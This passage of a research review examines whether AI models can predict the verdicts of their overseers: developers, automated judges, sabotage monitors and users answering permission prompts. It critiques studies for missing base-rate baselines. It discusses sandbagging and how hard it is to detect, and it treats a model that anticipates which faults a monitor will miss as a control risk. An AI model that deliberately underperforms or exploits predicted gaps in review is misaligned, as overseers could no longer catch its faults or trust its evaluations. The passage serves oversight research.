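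Blandfort and Pawar also gave a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, the record of each model's past behaviour. Its predictions had a correlation of +0.28, compared with +0.19 when the models read their own records. They also rewrote the description of the situation in the third person, because the word "you" might lead a model to imagine itself even when the question was about AI agents in general. This made little difference when the model saw the exact items.

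In an exploratory analysis, models asked to predict a different, named model's scores on academic questions gave answers that correlated more with their own scores (+0.28) than with the other model's (+0.21). A model's forecast of a developer's verdict on a command could similarly be its own opinion of the command. To check this, researchers can ask the model in a separate session whether it would reject each command itself. If these opinions predict the developer's verdicts as well as the forecasts do, the forecasts give no evidence that the model knows anything about her beyond what its own judgement would suggest.

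Failing to find specific knowledge means little if there is hardly anything specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour that other models do not have in common with it:

specific share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The specific share was about 0.04 for academic knowledge, because the models mostly scored low on the same subjects, and up to about 0.97 for following company rules. For a reviewer, r would compare her rejection rates for various kinds of action with other reviewers' rates. If r is 0.76 and c is 0.95, the specific share is 0.36, so a model has something to learn about her in particular.

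Predicting an overseer's decisions is only partly comparable to a model predicting its own behaviour. A model could in principle have inside information about its own behaviour, but it can learn about a developer only from what it reads. The researchers also measured most behaviour by sampling the model repeatedly, while a developer usually judges each action once. It is therefore easier to test predictions of her rejection rates than of her individual verdicts.

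### When a good forecast does not help a decision

Even an accurate forecast that is specific to one overseer may not help anyone decide what to do. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this from the overseer's side by studying an automatic overseer that watches an agent work and can let it continue, hand the task to a stronger system, or stop. Such overseers often estimate the probability that the agent will fail and intervene when that probability is high enough.

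In the paper's example, two tasks have the same risk score of 0.82. A stronger system could still rescue one of them, but the other is beyond saving, so the best choice is to stop. No rule that sees only the score can make the right choice for both. The overseer needs to know how much stepping in would improve the outcome:

advantage of stepping in = expected value if the overseer steps in − expected value if the agent continues

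The probability of failure concerns only what happens if the agent continues. Ordinary records can't show what would have happened under the other choices, because they contain the result of only one. Zhang and colleagues therefore used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They replayed each task to the same point several times and tried a different choice each time.

They then trained statistical models to guide the overseer, varying only what the models learned to predict and keeping the inputs, model type and method of setting thresholds the same. They measured *regret*, the average value lost compared with the best choice in hindsight. Regret was 0.51 for a model trained to predict failure and 0.09 for one trained to predict the value of stepping in.

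Better calibration did not help. Among tasks with a failure score above 0.7, stepping in was best for 46% and stopping for 48%, and the two kinds of task were mixed along the scale. Correcting another score, which was based on the agent's confidence, reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not change the regret, because the correction kept the tasks in the same order.

In that comparison, an idealised expert took over when the overseer stepped in. The researchers also ran a live test on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the stronger system. An overseer trained on the results of different choices handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%, while one that relied on failure scores handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. The design does not show how much of the gain came from better handovers and how much from stopping at better times. The advantage was small on two sets of reasoning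 questions, where the model could get help only by checking its own answer.

Forecasts of verdicts have the same limitation. Suppose an agent gives two deletions a 30% chance of rejection, an unexpected rejection wastes ten minutes, and asking the developer a question takes one. She will object to the first deletion only if the command affects the shared server, so a question removes the risk and saves two minutes on average. She may object to the second because she prefers to delete such files herself, which no question will change, so asking wastes a minute. To find out whether forecasts are useful, a team would have to compare the results of decisions made with and without them.

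### Why a score can be too low

A low score may mean that the model can't predict the overseer's decisions. It may also result from a poor prompt, the model's refusal to give a probability, or *sandbagging*, which is researchers' term for a model deliberately performing below its ability.

Refusals can depend on small changes in settings. Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused one question about its past behaviour with reasoning turned off but answered it with reasoning turned on. A question's wording can also lead models to deny a behaviour entirely. In the same study, the smaller models answered exactly zero 72% of the time when asked how often they would behave in certain ways, compared with 49% when asked the same questions about AI agents in general. An agent might similarly understate the chance that a developer will reject a command when the question calls it "your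 command", so researchers should also ask about "this command".

Evaluators should report refusals separately and replace each missing forecast with the baseline's. If a model with a skill of 0.12 refused to forecast a random half of the cases, its overall skill would be about 0.06. Dropping the refusals would hide this decrease, especially if the model refuses mainly on difficult cases.

Sandbagging is harder to recognise. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows an idea from forensic neuropsychology. People who don't know the answers to multiple-choice questions should score about as well as chance, so anyone who scores significantly worse must know some of the right answers and be avoiding them. The equivalent for forecasts is an AUC well below 0.5. With 30 rejections and 970 approvals, an unskilled forecaster has about a 3% chance of an AUC below 0.40. An AUC that low suggests that the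 forecasts contain information, because reversing their order would give an AUC above 0.60.

A score below chance would not prove that the model underperformed on purpose. Blandfort and Pawar found that some models consistently rated themselves strong on subjects where they gave in most often, which could be an honest mistake. A model can also sandbag without scoring below chance. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that one of them, Llama-3-8B, chose option E or F 58% of the time. Similarly, a forecaster that sandbagged by giving every action nearly the same percentage would look the same as one that had learned only the base rate.

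*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that a sandbagging model performs below its true ability, which researchers may not know. The paper therefore compares a model's answers under ordinary instructions with its answers in what appears to be a test of dangerous capabilities. Researchers could likewise give the model a neutral explanation for some forecasts and describe the safety test for others. If the model does much worse when the safety test is described, they should not treat the low score as a measure of its true ability. Equal scores would be less conclusive, because the model might underperform in both conditions.

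The most demanding of these tests suggests that detection is unreliable. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave investigators five models, two of which other researchers had trained to underperform on certain evaluations. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the investigators classified only one correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and missed one of the two that underperformed. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly.

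Training on a single correct worked example from the same evaluation restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so improvement after training was not a reliable sign of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to underperform in this way may be easier to restore than models that sandbag without being trained to.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* studies the harder case where the people or models supervising the training can't fully check the work. Showing the model example answers and then rewarding its own good answers reliably recovered the missing performance. According to the summary published by MATS, a research training programme, neither step was reliable alone, and the combination works only if the model can't tell training from real use. The Decoder's *Researchers may have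 found a way to stop AI models* adds that the tasks were short and that the tests did not distinguish honest failure from deliberate underperformance. Forecasting has an advantage here because supervisors can fully check forecasts against the recorded verdicts.

Fine-tuning on verdicts can also teach a model things it did not know, so a higher score afterwards does not prove that it was holding back. One or two examples can hardly teach a developer's habits, so a large improvement after so few suggests that the model already had the ability or had misunderstood the question. A gradual improvement over thousands of verdicts looks more like learning.

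### What a negative claim needs

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that thorough *elicitation*, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, helps evaluators avoid underestimating it. Before researchers claim that a model can't predict an overseer, they should at least try:

- several wordings of the question, with reasoning on and off, choosing the best on practice cases
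- examples of past verdicts, and token probabilities as well as stated percentages where available
- corrections for poor calibration or reversed forecasts, estimated from earlier cases
- fine-tuning on earlier verdicts
- a *positive control*, in which the same procedure asks for forecasts of an artificial monitor with a simple, known rule

If the model can't predict the artificial monitor's decisions even after seeing many of them, the procedure may be faulty or the model may not be trying. In either case, a low score on the real overseer is little evidence that the model can't predict that overseer. If the model does predict the artificial monitor, the procedure can detect at least some skill, though the model could still underperform only on the real overseer.

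The claim should also state how much skill the test could have missed. In the example of 1,000 actions, the baseline's Brier score was 0.0291, and the difference between model and baseline had a standard error of about 0.0015. Suppose another model improves on the baseline by 0.0005, with a similar standard error. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that improvement is about 0.0034, which is a skill of 0.12. That is as high as the well-calibrated model's skill, so the test has not shown that this model lacks skill.

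Before scoring the test data, Blandfort and Pawar chose a margin of 0.05 in correlation and the wording they would use for each possible result. They could claim to have ruled out a meaningful advantage only if the whole confidence interval was below the margin. A review test could use a skill of 0.05 as its margin, but if reviewers rejected 3% of actions, it would need many thousands of verdicts.

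### Five claims and their evidence

A report on a model's forecasts can make several claims of different strength.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| No skill beyond base rates | After thorough elicitation, the confidence interval for skill is entirely below a margin fixed in advance |
| Skill on individual cases | The model beats the strongest baseline within each type of action |
| Skill specific to this overseer | On actions that several overseers judged, its forecasts for her beat its forecasts for a typical reviewer, its own opinions and her overall strictness |
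| Skill that persists after a policy change | Its forecasts follow the changes in verdicts, stay the same elsewhere, and beat a literal reading of the new policy, before it sees any new verdicts |
| Use of the forecast without being asked | The agent acts differently for different overseers in sessions where nobody mentions forecasts |

A model could pass some of these tests without passing the ones before them. For example, it could adapt well to a new policy without knowing anything about a particular developer, and an agent could act on wrong forecasts.

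To test whether an agent uses its forecasts unprompted, researchers can give it the same task many times and choose at random which of two developers will review the work. The agent sees some of that developer's past verdicts. If one developer usually rejects deletions, and the agent checks before deleting more often when she is the reviewer, it is using what it has learned about her. Without random assignment, the researchers could not tell whether the agent was responding to the reviewer or was just being cautious about risky commands.

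If a model predicts no better than base rates would, the result is not control-relevant, although the review may still have weaknesses that anyone could find from its approval rates. If the model has skill on individual cases, whether that skill is control-relevant depends largely on how well it predicts which faulty actions the overseer will catch. Suppose an overseer catches 120 of 200 planted faults. If the model's forecasts can't separate these 120 from the 80 she missed, its skill comes from something else, such as telling faulty actions from sound ones, and gives little reason to rely on the review less. If the forecasts separate the two groups well, the skill is control-relevant, even if the model would predict any other reviewer equally well.

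Skill at predicting one particular overseer matters more when she is the only safeguard, and a team may be able to reduce it by rotating reviewers. Skill that remains after the review policy changes is more worrying, because rewriting the rules will not remove it. A model that uses its forecasts without being asked affects the review directly, but the effect may be good, as when an agent checks with the developer before a deletion she might reject.

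People could reasonably disagree about whether a model's general knowledge of its reviewers is a threat. A competent human colleague also knows what usually passes review, and few teams treat that as a threat. But one model may do the work of thousands of colleagues, so a reviewer blind spot that it can predict could affect far more actions. People could also disagree about whether the ability to predict reviewers matters before anyone has seen the agent use it. A team deciding whether to let an agent delete branches this week might reasonably wait for evidence of use. A company approving the same model for a year has more reason to take the ability itself into account, because new instructions or further training could change how the agent uses it.

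## What studies of predicting automated judges show

Companies often use one language model to grade another's answers. Two studies from 2026 tested whether a model can predict how such a judge will grade the model's answers, and both conclude that it can, at least with some help. Neither study compares the model's predictions with guesses based only on how often the judge gives each grade, so much of the reported success may come from these base rates.

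### Predicting GPT-5.4's scores

In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model trained only to continue text. The model answered a request, then scored its own answer from 0 to 9 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored the answer on the same scales. The researchers removed the model's scores before GPT-5.4 read the answer, so these predictions could not influence its scores.

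They measured agreement with the formula

agreement = (1 − average error ÷ 9)²

where the average error is the mean gap between the two sets of five scores. Perfect predictions have an agreement of 1. An error of one point on every attribute gives 0.79, and an error of three points gives 0.44. The paper calls this measure "calibration", but the model states no probabilities, so it is not calibration in the usual sense.

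Before training, the model saw a few examples of the required format and then scored its own answers to three sets of open-ended requests. After training, its agreement with GPT-5.4 rose from 0.70 to 0.75 on AlpacaEval, from 0.52 to 0.61 on Arena-Hard and from 0.50 to 0.61 on WildBench. These increases are roughly what would result if the typical error fell from 1.5 points to 1.2 on AlpacaEval and from about 2.6 to 2.0 on the other two.

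The training alternated between two phases. In the first, the model wrote eight answers to each request and scored each one, and training made it more likely to repeat those that earned a high reward. GPT-5.4's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence made up 70% of the reward, and the agreement between the model's scores and GPT-5.4's made up the other 30%. In the second phase, the researchers replaced the model's scores for these answers with GPT-5.4's and trained the model to reproduce the scores but not the answers. They chose examples from the whole scale because most of GPT-5.4's scores were near the middle, so a random selection would have taught the model little about very good and very bad answers.

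Zhang and colleagues trained the model on only 160 requests, which they take as a sign that training brought out an ability the model already had. But they went through the requests 15 times and collected eight answers to each request every time, so the model received feedback on up to 19,200 answers. That is enough to learn which scores GPT-5.4 usually gives, so the small number of requests does not show that the model already knew them.

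### Comparison with a constant forecast

Zhang and colleagues compare the untrained model with random guessing, but not with a forecaster that always predicts the judge's average scores. They do note, though, that if the reward fell linearly with the error, a model could earn most of the reward by predicting near the judge's average.

Random guessing is a much easier baseline to beat than giving every answer the same middling score. If GPT-5.4 gave every score from 0 to 9 equally often, random guesses would have an agreement of about 0.41, while scoring every answer 5 on every attribute, without reading it, would reach about 0.53. That is slightly better than the untrained model did on Arena-Hard and WildBench. The real scores probably weren't so evenly spread. Always guessing 5 would do even better if they were mostly near the middle, as in the training data, and worse if they were mostly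 near 0 and 9.

The paper's two worked examples illustrate the problem. In one, a user asks what kind of rifle an AK-47 is, and in the other, a user's flashcard program keeps shutting down. The untrained model answered both badly and gave itself the same five scores each time (8, 8, 8, 2 and 2). Its agreement with GPT-5.4 was 0.39 on the first answer and 0.47 on the second, while giving all 5s would have resulted in agreement of 0.54 and 0.51. After training, the model gave its two new answers different sets of scores, and its agreement was 0.83 on both, compared with 0.47 and 0.68 for all 5s. But the researchers picked these cases to show the effect of training, so they can't replace a proper baseline.

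A baseline fitted to earlier verdicts would be harder to beat, since it could predict a different typical score for each attribute. It would roughly match the trained model on Arena-Hard and WildBench if GPT-5.4's scores differed from these typical scores by about two points on average.

Some evidence suggests that the trained model does more than repeat a typical score. A forecaster that always predicts the same score does well when the judge's score is near that number and badly elsewhere. The untrained model had a similar weakness at both ends of the scale, but Zhang and colleagues report that the trained model's agreement with the judge held up across the whole range. The trained model must therefore have predicted lower scores for at least some of the answers that GPT-5.4 scored low. It may have done this by recognising difficult requests, which would require no knowledge of GPT-5.4.

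The model also assigned a probability to each of the ten possible digits. On a fourth set of requests, GPT-5.4's score was among the model's five most probable digits 77% of the time before training and 88% after. Picking five digits at random would succeed 50% of the time, but always picking GPT-5.4's five most common scores would also do better than that. For a stronger test, researchers could calculate the log score of the model's probabilities, a proper scoring rule, and compare it with that of a forecaster that always states how often GPT-5.4 gives each digit.

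The agreement formula can reward a risky guess over a cautious one. Zhang and colleagues squared it to penalize large errors more heavily, and a four-point error does lower agreement by 0.69 instead of the 0.44 it would without squaring. But the first point of error lowers agreement by 0.21 and the fourth by only 0.14. Suppose GPT-5.4 is equally likely to give an answer 2 or 8 on every attribute. A model that predicts 5 has an agreement of 0.44, while one that predicts 8 has an expected agreement of 0.56, although it will be six points off half the time.

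### Other judges and other answers

Zhang and colleagues also had two judges not used in training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, score the answers. Each cell shows the model's agreement with a judge before and after training.

| Requests | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.70 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.70 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.52 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.52 → 0.61 |
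| WildBench | 0.50 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.62 |

The improvement carried over to both new judges and was largest with Claude, so the training does not seem to have taught the model much about GPT-5.4 in particular. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has a general notion of quality, but it may just have stopped rating its own answers so highly. On these three collections, Claude gave the lowest quality scores and Gemini the highest, and the model's agreement improved more with stricter judges, as one would expect if the training mainly corrected overconfidence. The study did not include a control in which the model predicted a typical judge, which might have helped to separate the two explanations.

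Results from a second model, Llama-3-8B-Base, give less support to the idea that the ability exists before training. Its initial agreement with GPT-5.4 was 0.38 on Arena-Hard and 0.37 on WildBench, below the 0.41 that random guesses would get if the judge used every score equally often. Training raised agreement to 0.51 and 0.53, about what always guessing 5 would get under the same assumption.

The comparison before and after training has a further weakness, because the two versions scored different answers. The trained model earned part of its reward for agreement, so it could have learned to write answers whose scores were easier to predict. The researchers also tested a version trained without reinforcement learning, to see what each part of the training contributed. Its agreement still rose to 0.61 on Arena-Hard and 0.60 on WildBench, which suggests that easier answers were not the main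 cause of the rise in that version. But its answers had also changed, and GPT-5.4 rated their quality at 0.47 out of 1 on Arena-Hard, compared with 0.57 for the untrained model's answers. Having the model score the same answers before and after training would solve this problem.

The researchers also left out answers whose scores they could not read, which would make the model's results look better than they are if it made more formatting mistakes on difficult requests. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

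### *RPRA* and the report card

In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) set models the harder task of predicting their grade before writing an answer. The aim was to let a small model on a phone answer the questions it predicts it will do well on and send the rest to a larger model.

The study tested eleven models with 0.9 billion to 120 billion parameters. The questions came from five datasets: competition mathematics (AIME 2024), scientific programming (SciCode), medical exams (MedQA), factual topics (LongFact) and university-level exams (MMLU-Pro). The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, read all eleven models' answers to a question at once, along with any reference answer, and graded each one "great", "ok" or "bad". Each forecast was a single word, so the researchers could measure only accuracy, which is not a proper scoring rule for probabilities.

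When models had no examples or other help, their accuracy varied widely between datasets. Models trained to reason before answering often did better than the others, while the smaller models typically did no better than random guessing. Llama 3.3 70B was predicting its own grading, although nobody told it so. Help from the researchers later raised its accuracy on LongFact by 67 percentage points, so its initial accuracy there was at most 33%, no better than guessing among three grades.

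That help was a "report card" based on earlier grades. For each dataset, and each subject within MMLU-Pro, it listed the grade that the model's answers had most often received, which gave the model a summary of the base rates. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, had the largest average gain. The table shows the changes in its accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Grade on the report card | Change with the report card | Change after fine-tuning |
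|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | bad | +91 | +66 |
| SciCode | bad | +90 | +65 |
| MMLU-Pro | bad | +55 | +64 |
| MedQA | bad | +28 | +46 |
| LongFact | ok | +12 | +19 |

Ashley and colleagues do not report the accuracy of always predicting the grade on the card, and they show the frequencies of the grades only in charts. The gains still allow a rough comparison. A rise of 90 points on SciCode means Llama 3.2 1B was right at most 10% of the time without the card and at least 90% of the time with it. By far the simplest explanation is that it had predicted better grades and then repeated the "bad" on the card. If so, always predicting "bad" would have been just as accurate.

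An appendix supports this reading, reporting that the models' predictions tended to vary less than the actual grades because the models sorted questions into broad categories. To show skill on individual questions, a model would have to predict which of its answers within a dataset would be graded better or worse than usual.

The card could also contain information that no model could work out from the question. The researchers limited the length of the reasoning models' output, which made some of them do poorly on AIME. A DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters most often got a grade of "bad" on AIME, and the card raised its accuracy at predicting its grades there by 75 points. Without the card, the model may have correctly judged that it could solve the problems but not known that the limit would cut it off.

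The abstract's figure of "up to 55%" is the average gain for Llama 3.2 1B. Across all eleven models, the average gain was about 13 points and the median was 8. MobileLLM, the smallest, lost 10 points on average and 43 on SciCode, although its card listed "bad" for every dataset and it only had to copy that word.

The researchers fine-tuned four of the smaller models to answer with the grade the judge had given. Their average change in accuracy ranged from −2 to +52 points. These models no longer saw a report card, but they could learn the same base rates from their training data. Ashley and colleagues say the predictions were much better for the smaller models, whose grades were more concentrated. A constant forecast would also be most accurate for those models.

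All these gains come from comparing results on different questions. The results without help come from three-quarters of each dataset, and the results with a report card or fine-tuning come from the remaining quarter. AIME was split into 22 problems and 8, so each of the 8 is worth 12.5 points. The split did prevent the cards from revealing the grades on the test questions.

### The reversed rubric

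Ashley and colleagues repeated the test with a rubric that rewarded faults: an answer had to be wrong, irrelevant and confusing to earn a "great". The models predicted these grades less accurately than the ordinary ones, but most still beat random guessing on most datasets. The researchers suggest that, besides the cards, the models relied on an understanding of themselves or of the questions' difficulty.

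Base rates could also produce this result. Under the reversed rubric, an answer counts as "great" only if it fails on all six criteria, and as "bad" if it does well on even one, such as clarity. A judge that followed these rules strictly would rate almost every normal answer "bad", so a forecaster that always predicted "bad" would rarely be wrong.

It is also doubtful that the test measured self-knowledge. According to the appendix, the tested model had to predict how a judge would grade "an arbitrary model", given that model's report card. The prompt did not describe the new rubric, so the tested model could learn about the change only from the grades on the card. If those grades came from the new rubric, repeating them would again be enough to beat random guessing. A better test would describe both rubrics to the model, as in the policy-change test.

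Report cards still generally helped with a different judge, GPT OSS 120B. But this judge was harsher and sometimes gave nearly all the answers the same grade, which makes predicting the most common grade every time even more accurate.

### From quality grades to flags

Even a well-controlled study of predicting quality grades would not show that a model can predict a monitor's scores. The judge in *RPRA* graded answers for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, format and adherence to instructions. The monitors in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of detecting sabotage by AI agents, instead look for signs that the agent went beyond its task or against the user's wishes, for example by sharing information or weakening protections, and give a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

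An action can get a high quality grade and still look suspicious to a monitor, or the reverse. A quality judge might rate the command to delete old branches "great" if it is correct, concise and clearly described, but a monitor may still flag it because it affects the shared server. A clumsy command that searches the wrong folder would get a poor grade but raise little suspicion. To predict flags, a model has to account for how the monitor interprets the limits of a request, and neither study tests whether models can do this.

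The judges in both studies read a finished answer, while the monitors in *Telling FIBS* read the agent's messages, its actions so far and the results of those actions. An agent that forecasts a flag before it acts doesn't yet know the result the monitor will read.

Flags are also much rarer than poor grades, which makes a measure like Zhang and colleagues' agreement almost useless. Suppose a monitor gives 97% of actions a suspicion score of 5 and the other 3% a score of 90, and flags everything above 50. A forecaster that always predicts 5 would miss every flag, but its agreement, adapted to a scale of 100, would still be 0.97.

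*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) treats it as an open question whether language-model monitors can reliably identify misbehaviour, so a model that recognises its own misbehaviour may still wrongly predict whether a monitor will flag it. Zhang and colleagues warn that their training method could help a model anticipate automated oversight. This is plausible because the method needs only an overseer's scores, but they tested it only on the quality of answers.

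### The search for a direct test

As of early October 2026, two searches of a large preprint archive and one general web search had found no published study that has a model forecast a monitor's verdicts on an agent's actions and scores the forecasts properly. The searches did not cover papers on control protocols (procedures for using AI systems that may not be trustworthy), news reports, or system cards (documents that companies publish about new models). Such a test may therefore exist, especially inside a company.

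The closest study the searches found is about coding agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks and asked a separate session of each model to estimate the probability that the work would succeed. Unlike the two studies of judges, this one reports base rates, AUCs and confidence intervals.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast after seeing the finished code | AUC before any code | AUC after seeing the finished code |
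|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were far too confident. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a constant forecast of 73% would have a Brier score of 0.37, compared with 0.23 for a constant forecast of 35%. The models were also poor at telling successes from failures. Seeing the finished code did not help and may have made them slightly worse, but with only 100 tasks the differences were not significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures a model that would otherwise think about how hard the task is.

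Telling the models to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, but a simple statistical correction of the original forecasts lowered it to 0.01. The instructions did not improve this model's AUC, which was 0.55 with them and 0.58 without. They may have helped Gemini and Claude distinguish successes from failures, but those gains were not significant.

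This study uses code tests to decide the outcome, so it measures whether a model can predict faults in its own work. A monitor could still flag code that passes every test if the agent changed files the user had not mentioned.

*The Agent Knew* (2026) uses a method closer to what this test needs. It compares ways of predicting whether an agent will lie, and the researchers froze all the forecasters before collecting new data. Across 959 new episodes with 65 lies, a forecaster that used the agent's internal activity had an AUC of 0.85. A monitor that read only the agent's actions had 0.70, and one that also read its written reasoning had 0.68. In this study, the monitors forecast the agent's conduct. If researchers instead asked the agent to forecast a monitor's flags, the same design would test whether the agent can anticipate its monitor.

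## What studies of predicting human approvals show

Human approvals are much better documented than monitors' flags. Researchers have tried to predict how phone users answer permission prompts, whether maintainers merge or close pull requests, and whether conference committees accept or reject papers. Most report success, but in several studies, always predicting the same answer would have done about as well or better.

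### Phone permissions before language models

In early 2016, most Android phones let an app use every permission that the user had accepted when installing it. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues studied whether software could learn what each user would have allowed. About once a day for six weeks, they used phone prompts to ask 131 people whether they would have permitted something an app had just done, such as reading their location. The answers had no effect on the app. Participants wanted to deny 60% of the 4,224 requests.

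The study reports accuracy for the median participant. Allowing every request, as most phones then did, matched that person's answers 25% of the time. Newer phones asked once for each app and permission and then reused the answer, which matched 84.6% of the time. A statistical classifier that also used the person's earlier answers and the circumstances, such as whether the app was visible on the screen, reached 92.2%. A version that learned from other people's answers and from 12 prompts to the user reached 96.8%.

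Always allowing requests is right 25% of the time for the median participant, so always denying them would be right 75% of the time. Wijesekera and colleagues also tested a classifier that had none of the person's answers and relied on phone habits, such as how they locked the screen, and on the circumstances of the request. Its median accuracy was 75%, the same as always denying, though the researchers call this a threefold improvement on always allowing.

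Knowing a person's usual answer helps even more. Fifty-three percent of participants denied either at most 10% or at least 90% of requests. Always predicting the usual answer would be right at least 90% of the time for each of these people, and since they are more than half of the group, the rule's median accuracy is also at least 90%. The classifier's 92.2% is at most about two points better. A real system would first have to learn the usual answer, but this is quick for these people, because the version that used prompts was already 96.6% accurate for them after one prompt.

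The other 47% varied their answers, so predicting those answers is a better test. For this group, predicting that people would repeat their first answer was right 64.5% of the time, while the classifier was right 75.5% of the time. With 12 prompts, accuracy rose to about 80%. This suggests some skill at predicting individual decisions, although the study doesn't report how accurate it would have been to always predict each person's usual answer.

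### Data requests by AI agents

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. For tasks such as booking a flight, participants decided which of their personal data the assistant could share with which tool. They answered yes or no, and could either make the answer permanent or have the assistant ask again next time. The researchers tried to predict only the permanent answers, and excluded people who had given few of them. The remaining 181 people had made 7,563 permanent decisions, granting the request in 5,244 of them (69.3%).

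The predictor had two parts. OpenAI's o3-mini read the person's earlier decisions and some background, such as age group and attitude to privacy. A *collaborative filter*, the kind of system shops use to recommend products, looked for people with similar past decisions. Together they were right 85.1% of the time. Always predicting "yes" would have been right 69.3% of the time, so the predictor made about half as many errors.

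Most of this improvement did not depend on a language model. The collaborative filter uses only who is deciding and which data the agent requests, without interpreting any text, and it reached 83.3% alone. Combining it with o3-mini added 1.8 points. That gain may overstate o3-mini's contribution, because the researchers set the filter's threshold so that it wrongly allowed and wrongly denied requests at equal rates. A threshold chosen for accuracy could have given the filter a higher score.

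The paper's headline accuracy of 94.4% covers only the 25.9% of decisions the predictor was most confident about. The predictor was about 82% accurate on the rest. The collaborative filter alone did slightly better, with 95.8% accuracy on its most confident 27.3% of decisions.

Confident predictions are often about requests that nearly everyone answers the same way. For example, the predictor was right every time about hobbies and interests, but the published spread of answers implies that about 97% of people gave the same answer. For payment details, about 63% gave the same answer, and the predictor was right only 59.1% of the time. These comparisons are rough because the two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same answers.

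When the predictor had none of a person's past decisions, it was 66.9% accurate, which is worse than always predicting "yes". Its predictions were still somewhat informative, because it predicted approval for 66% of the requests that users had granted and only 31% of those they had denied. But it was too cautious, since users had granted 53% of the requests it predicted they would deny.

Giving the predictor a person's past decisions on one to four tasks raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, to 77.7%. Part of this gain probably came from learning whether the person usually says yes. The predictor was right only 49% of the time for one participant, who shared data freely for travel, health and smart-home tasks but refused for social media, finance and shopping. Wu and colleagues suspect that it carried this person's approval rate over from one group of tasks to the other.

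The study also left out one-time answers. A deployed agent would have to predict those too, including answers from people who haven't settled on a rule. When the assistant asked for data that a task needed, participants gave a permanent answer only about 45% of the time. Most of their one-time answers were approvals, so the approval rate for all requests may well have been higher than 69.3%.

### When the model makes the decision

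*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' decisions with those of 307 smartphone users. The users each wrote a short statement of their privacy preferences, then decided whether to let popular apps use things like their camera, contacts or location. They denied 56% of the 14,682 requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with 66.5% of their decisions when it knew nothing about the user and 70.4% when it had the user's statement. Mistral Medium 3's agreement rose from 67.4% to 69.9%.

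Always predicting a denial would have been right 56% of the time, but predicting the most common answer to each request is a stronger baseline. A model that isn't given the user's statement gives every user the same answer to each request, so it can't be more accurate than this baseline. Mistral was 67.4% accurate without the statement, so the baseline must be at least that accurate. GPT-4o was 70.4% accurate with the statement, which is at most three points better than the baseline and possibly no better.

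The results also varied widely with the kind of request.

| Kind of request | Users denied | Always predicting the more common answer | GPT-4o with the user's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No situation described | 60% | 60% | 71.0% |
| Matter of preference | 54% | 54% | 65.9% |
| Essential to what the user is doing | 8% | 92% | 91.4% |
| Clearly unnecessary | 55% | 55% | 55.3% |

GPT-4o did no better than a constant answer on the last two kinds. It denied about 87% of the clearly unnecessary requests, while users denied 55%. It may not have misjudged the users, because the researchers had told it to make a good decision that weighed security as well as the user's wishes, not to forecast what the user would do. It might have scored higher if they had asked for a forecast.

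Groschupp and colleagues also report that GPT-4o could handle 64% of the decisions automatically without allowing anything the user had denied. They accepted its approvals only when it was completely confident, but accepted its denials much more readily. The published totals imply that GPT-4o denied about 65% of all requests, so nearly all of its automatic decisions must have been denials, which cannot wrongly allow anything. Users had wanted to allow 30% of the requests it denied.

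The researchers then showed participants some of GPT-4o's decisions with its reasons and asked whether they agreed. In 611 cases, the participant and the model had made opposite allow-or-deny decisions.

| Participant's first decision | Cases | Later agreed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | 220 | 27% |
| Allow | 326 | 60% |
| Allow once | 65 | 65% |

Groschupp and colleagues use these reactions to calculate an adjusted score that counts the model as right whenever the user came to agree with it. For requests with no situation described, this raises its agreement from 71.0% to 86.9%. The adjusted score may be a fair guide to whether people would be content with the model's decisions, but it doesn't measure prediction, because participants had read the model's argument before they answered again. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate being right from being persuasive. They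 also had no comparison group that reconsidered without seeing an argument, so some participants might have changed their minds anyway.

A forecasting test has to score the model against the reviewer's first answer, given before the reviewer reads the model's explanation. If researchers used the second answer, given after reading it, the model could improve its score by writing more convincing explanations without getting better at predicting reviewers.

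### Pull requests and the F1 score

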